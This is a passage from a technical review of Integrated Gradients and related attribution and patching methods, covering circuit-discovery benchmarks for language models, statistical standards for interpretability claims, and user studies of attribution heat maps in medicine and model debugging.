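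Redundancy between components could explain why exact patching did not always find the best circuit. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce the answer, so that $F = 1 - (1 - u)(1 - v)$, with both at 1 on the original prompt and both at 0 on the other. Replacing either one alone has no effect, so exact patching gives both a score of zero, as does the plain gradient. A circuit built from these scores would leave out both components and fail to produce the answer. EAP-IG moves both components together, finds an average gradient of ½ for each, and gives each a score of ½ in magnitude. These scores are worse estimates of the individual effects but more useful for deciding which components to include in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues did not test whether redundancy explains their results.

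The averaging also seems to need only a few steps. Hanna and colleagues found that three would have been enough, and they used five to be safe. They also tried averaging only the two gradients at the ends of the path, one for each prompt. EAP-IG beat this on just one of the six tasks. Much of EAP-IG's advantage therefore comes from including the second prompt's gradient, and the points in between add little.

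They also warn against judging a circuit by how closely it resembles a known one. The smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the nodes in a manually identified IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, extended the comparison to larger models and harder tasks. Besides IOI, it covers arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours that the prompt has just named, and school science questions from a set called ARC. Mueller and colleagues build circuits of many sizes from each method's scores and plot faithfulness against size. They summarise the curve in two ways:

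- *Distance* is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best, and it means that the circuits reproduce the full model's preference for the correct answer.
- *Performance* is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components that oppose the correct answer can prefer that answer more strongly than the full model does.

Each cell below gives distance, then performance, on the public test data. All methods used activations from a second prompt as the replacement values.

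| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.02 / 2.30 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.49 / 1.21 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 / 1.29 | 0.04 / 3.20 | 0.03 / 2.07 | not run |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 2.08 | 0.01 / 1.60 | not run |
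| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 0.98 | not run |
| Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| Colours, Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 / 1.49 | 0.06 / 1.64 | 0.07 / 1.57 | not run |
| Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.13 / 0.79 | not run |
| Science (easy), Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 1.53 | 0.04 / 1.70 | not run |
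| Science (easy), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 1.04 | 0.30 / 0.71 | not run |
| Science (hard), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.98 | 0.37 / 0.63 | not run |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method on average. On performance, it beats the plain gradient in all eleven rows here and in nine of eleven on the private test data. On distance, it is ahead in four rows, behind in three and tied in four, and its slightly better average depends on a single row, IOI on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues select edges by signed score for performance and by absolute score for distance, so averaging gradients may mainly help to distinguish components that support the answer from those that oppose it.

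Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it takes so much computation, which may partly explain this. It also tests each edge separately, so it can miss redundant edges. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that would have taken more than a week.

The benchmark includes one small transformer that researchers trained to contain a known IOI circuit. The score on this model is AUROC, the chance that a method ranks an edge from the circuit above one outside it. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.71. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the random ranking's 0.44. EAP-IG-inputs does best on the benchmark's other models, but here it did slightly worse than EAP, which uses the plain gradient. One small model is not much evidence, however.

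Later entries improved on these results by building on the same scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a trained pruning method, which raised performance on IOI from 1.85 to 2.43 for GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen. Another team discarded edges whose EAP-IG scores changed sign between samples of the same task. Its circuits had a distance equal to or lower than that of EAP-IG-inputs in most of the rows it entered, but on the colour questions with Llama the distance rose from 0.14 to 0.45.

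### Sparse features and relevance patching

A neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of such components hard to read. Marks and colleagues instead built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's vector as a sum of many directions, called features, plus a remainder they don't capture. Only a few features are active at a time. Marks and colleagues used IG to estimate the effect of patching each feature and kept the remainder as a separate node.

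In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) repeated this analysis for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But performance collapsed when they removed the remainders from the residual stream (the running total that each block adds to). The feature circuit is much smaller than the neuron circuit, but it still depends heavily on parts that nobody has named.

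Their paper mainly introduced relevance patching, an alternative to IG. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. The backward pass treats some parts of the network as constants, including the attention weights and the scale factor in layer normalisation. Like attribution patching, relevance patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

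Relevance patching fixes the earlier example by freezing the scale factor. If normalisation divides $a$ by a constant $c$, replacing $a$ with $-a$ changes the result by $-2a/c$, which is exactly right. Layer IG with five steps would still predict no effect, because the gradient along the line from $-a$ to $a$ is close to zero except near the midpoint, where the vector almost vanishes. But when the other prompt merely doubles the vector, relevance patching predicts a large effect even though normalisation removes the difference. The plain gradient correctly predicts no effect in that case.

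On trained models, relevance patching approximated exact patching much better than attribution patching did. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured each method's correlation with exact patching over 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. On sparse feature circuits, relevance patching was about as faithful as IG with ten steps and needed much less computation. A correlation does not show whether the estimated effects are the right size. The user also has to choose suitable propagation rules for each architecture.

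### Correcting individual estimates

Researchers who want an accurate effect for each component, and not just a good circuit, have other options. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If the patch changes a component by $\delta$, the corrected estimate is

$$\delta \cdot \nabla F(a) + \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For $F = a^2$, with $a$ going from 1 to 3, the gradient predicts a change of 4 and the correction adds another 4, which gives the true change of 8. The correction takes one extra backward pass. It can't detect a flat region with sharp edges, because for $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a)$ at $a = 2$ the second derivative is zero as well. A version with several steps reduces this problem by recalculating both terms along the path.

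Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component's own activation function. The full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based only on the component made the estimates worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps of their method reduced the error by up to 82%.

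They estimate that IG would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model of that size, probably because they assume a separate path for every component. EAP-IG uses one path for all components, which would explain how MIB could run it on the same model.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) show how inefficient separate paths can be in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. In layers of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons each, they applied IG to the 256 neurons with the largest estimated effects and kept the plain gradient for the rest. The error in the table is the total absolute error as a share of the total absolute effect.

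| Method | Error, IOI | Error, factual questions | Error, subject–verb agreement | Seconds per layer, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.474% | 1.828% | 1.404% | 0.29 |
| IG on 256 neurons, 4 steps | 1.313% | 1.757% | 0.924% | 73.76 |
| IG on 256 neurons, 8 steps | 1.313% | 1.757% | 0.924% | 147.10 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 1.725% | 0.909% | 2.61 |
| Exact patching of 256 neurons, with a correction for the rest | 0.952% | 1.230% | 0.723% | 2.69 |
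| Exact patching of every neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 125.24 |

Eight steps of IG on 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. When only one component changes, IG only approximates what one extra run computes exactly, so there is little reason to use it. Four and eight steps gave the same error, which suggests that almost all the remaining error came from the neurons still scored with the plain gradient.

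The approximation with the lowest error uses some of its exact measurements to correct the gradient's estimates. On a single prompt, many of the estimates' errors have the same sign, so Zhang and colleagues patch a representative sample of 64 neurons, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they have not checked. They use the other 192 measurements to check the neurons with the largest estimates.

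The plain gradient's error is under 2% here, but its correlation in GPT-2 Large was 0.006. The two tests use different models and interventions of different sizes. Replacing one neuron out of 14,336 is a small enough change that a straight-line estimate should work well, while the GPT-2 Large test makes a large change by replacing the whole output of an MLP block.

### Claims that go beyond the tests

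A patching experiment measures the effect of a particular replacement on a particular set of prompts. Mueller and colleagues note that the second prompt, which supplies the replacement values, largely defines the task. If that prompt is an IOI sentence with a name changed to a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses the correct name over a random name, not how it produces the correct name in the first place. When EAP used average activations instead of values from a second prompt, its distance on IOI with GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29, partly because the benchmark's own test uses a second prompt.

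Results may also not carry over to other tasks. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits for one task on another and found that the overlap between two circuits poorly predicted how well one would work on the other's task. A circuit for naming categories, such as "gems" for diamonds, reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital–country task. With the same overlap, the capital–country circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

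Several papers from 2026 call for researchers to be more explicit about such limits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) addresses causal claims that go beyond the evidence. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It audits ten such papers, including work on circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders. For a circuit found with EAP-IG, the assumptions would include that the second prompt changes only what the researcher intends and that edges scored separately still work together.

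Asiaee proposes a statistical standard. The researcher first states which prompts and which interventions the claim covers, and then reports the average result with a confidence interval. For activation patching, the result could be the share of the original behaviour that a patch restores:

$$\frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}}{F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. By the simplest bound in the paper, estimating the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 independent tests, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes 18,445.

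That bound assumes the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. People often check results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear, which makes them more likely to report a chance result. Asiaee therefore also gives intervals that stay valid however often someone checks. After 1,000 tests, the simplest version has a margin of 0.095, compared with 0.043 for the fixed design. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to the variance in the data reached the same conclusions with 10 to 30 times fewer tests. Asiaee applied the method to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and to image classifiers, confirming some claims of high fidelity but finding no statistical support for some apparent differences between methods.

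The same caution applies to the benchmark results, because MIB's public test set for the colour questions has only 50 examples. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two methods on those questions is weak evidence that one is better. For an average of 50 scores between 0 and 1, the simple bound gives a margin of 0.19, though it does not apply directly to distance, which is not an average of that kind.

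## What happened when people used the attributions

### Finding faults in networks

Sundararajan and colleagues found a design fault in a chemistry network by looking at its IG scores. The network predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, and its inputs describe each atom and each pair of atoms. Several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores even though they had different neighbours, which should matter in chemistry. They then examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with that about pairs. As a result, any two atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically.

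The plain gradient would probably have given the same clue, since it also treats interchangeable atoms alike. Completeness was more useful for another molecule, where the researchers added up scores to find how much each group of atom pairs contributed to the output, which gradients don't allow. Bonded pairs contributed 46% of the output, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

They also trained a network to predict what type of answer a question calls for. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for a number. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the word "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer, which they called an undesirable correlation. That is plausible, but they don't report testing it by changing the name. A simple test would be to put other first names in the same question and compare the probabilities of a yes/no answer. Comparing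 only the predicted types could miss the effect, because "did" is probably enough for a yes/no prediction by itself.

### Changing the question

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues carried out such checks in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018). The team, which included two of IG's inventors, studied three networks that answer questions about images, tables and passages of text. For the image network, they used an empty question with the same image as the baseline, so the scores covered only the question's words.

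One question was "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and the network correctly answered "very". Only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", had high scores. The network still answered "very" when the researchers asked how spherical the bricks were, as the low score for "symmetrical" had suggested it would.

Across many questions, generic words such as "what", "how" and "many" often got the highest scores, while informative nouns often scored close to zero. The researchers used the generic words to write phrases that add nothing to a question's meaning, and put these phrases in front of every question. As a control, they did the same with phrases made of low-scoring words.

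| Phrase before the question | Accuracy of the image network |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| Control: "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| Control: "tell me" | 51.3% |
| Control: "answer this" | 55.7% |

If a question counts as correct only when the network answers it correctly with all three phrases, accuracy falls to 19% for the high-scoring phrases and 46.9% for the controls.

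This tests whether attributions predict the effects of interventions. The researchers use IG scores from the original questions to predict which words will change the answer, then change the wording and run the network again. The measured accuracy doesn't depend on IG, so the prediction could have failed, but it held up well. Length doesn't explain the result, since "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words.

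The same approach worked on the network for tables, whose accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.3% under all the high-scoring phrases combined and to 27.1% under the control phrases. That comparison somewhat overstates IG's advantage, because there were four high-scoring phrases and only two controls. The gap was still clear for single phrases. The high-scoring phrase "in not many words" lowered accuracy to 15.6%, while the control phrase "do you know" lowered it to 31.2%.

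Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 existing attacks on the network that reads passages. Each attack adds a misleading sentence to the passage. Their attribution scores suggested that an attack would fail more often when its sentence leaves out a noun or adjective that the network relies on. Of the attacks that left out such a word, 63% failed, compared with 40% of the others.

The experiments don't compare IG with the plain gradient, or even with a list of the most common question words, so another method might have suggested the same phrases. An IG score describes how a word contributed to one answer relative to an empty question, but the attacks add words to questions that didn't contain them, which tests a looser prediction. A fall in accuracy also doesn't show whether a word with twice the score has twice the effect.

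A word can score zero and still have a large effect, as the word of praise did in the earlier sentiment example. This contradicts Mudrakarta and colleagues' statement that influential variables always get some attribution. Their interventions are better evidence than low scores for their conclusion that the image network ignores important words. When they replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun such as "tweet", 75.6% of the answers that had been correct stayed the same.

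Some of that stability comes from the image. The network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question at all, and more than half with every word except "color" deleted.

### Doctors with heat maps

The 2017 paper also suggested that eye specialists could use IG to decide borderline cases of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested this with ten ophthalmologists: five generalists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow. The ophthalmologists graded 1,796 images from 1,612 patients with diabetes on a five-level severity scale. They worked without help, with a chart of the network's predicted grades, or with the chart and an IG heat map. The researchers compared their grades with a reference standard that experts had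 set by adjudication.

The predicted grades alone made the doctors more accurate. When the doctors also saw the heat map, they were more accurate than without help for patients who had the disease ($p < 0.001$), but less accurate for patients who did not ($p = 0.006$). The table gives the results for detecting at least moderate disease.

| | No help | Predicted grades | Grades and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
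| Ill patients correctly identified | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Other patients correctly cleared | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the predicted grades. The differences between the last two columns are small compared with the uncertainty, but would matter if real. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had at least moderate disease, the heat map would help doctors find about one more case and cause about five more false alarms.

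A heat map may cause false alarms because it highlights whichever pixels affected the output, even in a healthy eye, and a doctor may mistake a highlighted spot for a lesion. The study can't confirm this explanation. It also had no condition with a plain gradient map or a meaningless one, so it doesn't show whether the doctors responded to the content of the IG scores or just to seeing something highlighted. Sayres and colleagues conclude that for most cases the heat map was no more effective than the grades alone.

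The blog post *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) gives a more favorable impression. It attributes the higher accuracy to the predictions and heat maps together and doesn't mention the loss of accuracy for healthy patients. Both of its example cases come from the condition without heat maps.

### Looking for a fault nobody has mentioned

The doctors were judging patients, whereas a developer has to judge the network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. They saw photographs, the network's predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, then rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the networks had faults. These are the median ratings:

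| Network | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People who saw IG maps gave the same median rating to the sound network and the one that relied on the background, while people who saw plain gradients preferred the sound one. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that gradients are better for this task, but it doesn't support the idea that IG's extra axioms help a user. We can't learn much about any of the methods from the low ratings in the last row, because participants mostly based them on the network's wrong predictions.

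The IG maps probably contained the relevant information. In a separate test, the researchers used a network that classified birds and dogs by their backgrounds and compared each method's maps with a mask of the background. IG matched the mask about as well as the gradient did. Most participants also said that the maps for the faulty dog network did not highlight what they had expected, but they didn't reject the network.

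Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, repeated the exercise with 200 people and told only half of the groups which spurious signals to look for. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or no explanation. Nobody saw IG. Without a warning, the median rating of the faulty network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, so the maps made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the network. A warning didn't lower the SmoothGrad rating. The only group that rejected the faulty network had a warning and used a method that tests for a concept the user names, such as a stripe.

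The study did include IG in its computed measures, which explain part of the difficulty. One set of networks had learned to rely on a small tag in the corner of the image. The researchers took IG maps of tagged dog photographs and scored their visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The score was 0.79 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.77 for networks that ignored it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a network relied on it when it did not. Gradient maps were no better, scoring 0.71 and 0.76 respectively.

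A developer who looks only at images without the tag has a different problem, because an attribution can't give credit to a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users who suspect a visible signal to compute attributions on images that contain it, for the class associated with it. This is a sensible way to confirm a suspicion, but the user must already have one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply from the same year (2022), argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals after all.

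### Learning how a network behaves

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* whether people could learn something from attributions and use it on new inputs. Participants worked with networks that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. This task suits the test because people are right only about 60% of the time, so they can't rely on what they already know. BERT's accuracy is 89.8%.

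Participants guessed the network's answer for each review, then edited the review to lower the network's confidence, watching the confidence change as they typed. Some participants saw highlights from IG or another attribution method on the 20 practice reviews. The ten test reviews, mixed in with the practice ones, had no highlights.

The participants made more than 40% of their edits in the highlighted text. But on the test reviews, those who had practised with IG were not clearly better at predicting BERT's answers or lowering its confidence than those who had practised without any explanation. A simple linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT did help. Its weights are the same for every review, so a participant could learn that certain words signal a fake and look for them next time. A word's IG score, however, may differ between reviews.

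### The axioms as a reason to choose IG

Researchers who apply IG often cite its axioms. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020), which studies networks meant to help blind people, chose IG because it "satisfies the necessary axioms". The results depend little on whether the axioms justify that choice, since the researchers used the scores only to write harder questions, and the network's wrong answers show its weaknesses either way. In *Deep Learning Volumetric Segmentation for Prediction of Cavity Geometry*, Zingaro, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict the shape of cavities in a uranium mine. Their reason for choosing IG is more modest, that it takes less computation than the alternatives they considered. But they use a baseline of zero, and one of their inputs is each point's distance from the drill hole. The baseline therefore puts every point in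 the rock as close to the hole as possible, which cannot happen around a real cavity.

*Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (Mayank, Yogesh and colleagues, June 2026) relies more on the axioms. The researchers trained a small transformer to detect regions where fast solar wind catches up with slow wind, using 11 measurements at each of 864 points in time. They write that completeness and sensitivity make IG preferable to plain saliency maps, and they use it to rank the measurements. Proton density ranks first with 24.3% of the attribution, and magnetic field strength ranks second with 21.6%. Two measures of sideways flow together get about 14%, and the researchers conclude that this deflection is a consistent but underrated sign of such regions.

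Completeness doesn't justify these percentages, because the researchers averaged the absolute values of the scores. Suppose density scores 5 at one moment and −5 at another, while speed scores 2 at both. Density contributes nothing to the total change in output and speed contributes all 4 points, but the absolute values give density 71% of the importance. This could plausibly have happened here, since density had both positive and negative scores within the regions.

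The sensitivity axiom doesn't help much either. It guarantees a feature a non-zero score only when that feature alone differs from the baseline and the difference changes the output. Mayank and colleagues describe it as covering any feature whose difference changes the output, but here up to 9,504 features differ at once. Saturation would have been a better argument against the plain gradient.

IG does establish that the network responds to the sideways flow somewhere between the baseline and the input. There is also good evidence, independent of the network, that deflection accompanies these regions in the solar wind. When the researchers lined up 676 events and averaged them, the flow direction swung by 2 to 3 degrees at the boundary between the two streams.

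But it doesn't show how much the network relies on deflection. The two measures of sideways flow carry almost the same information, so if the network added one and subtracted the other, both could get large scores even though it hardly responded to deflection. The researchers could settle this by setting both measures to their baseline values in the test events and counting how many regions the network then misses.
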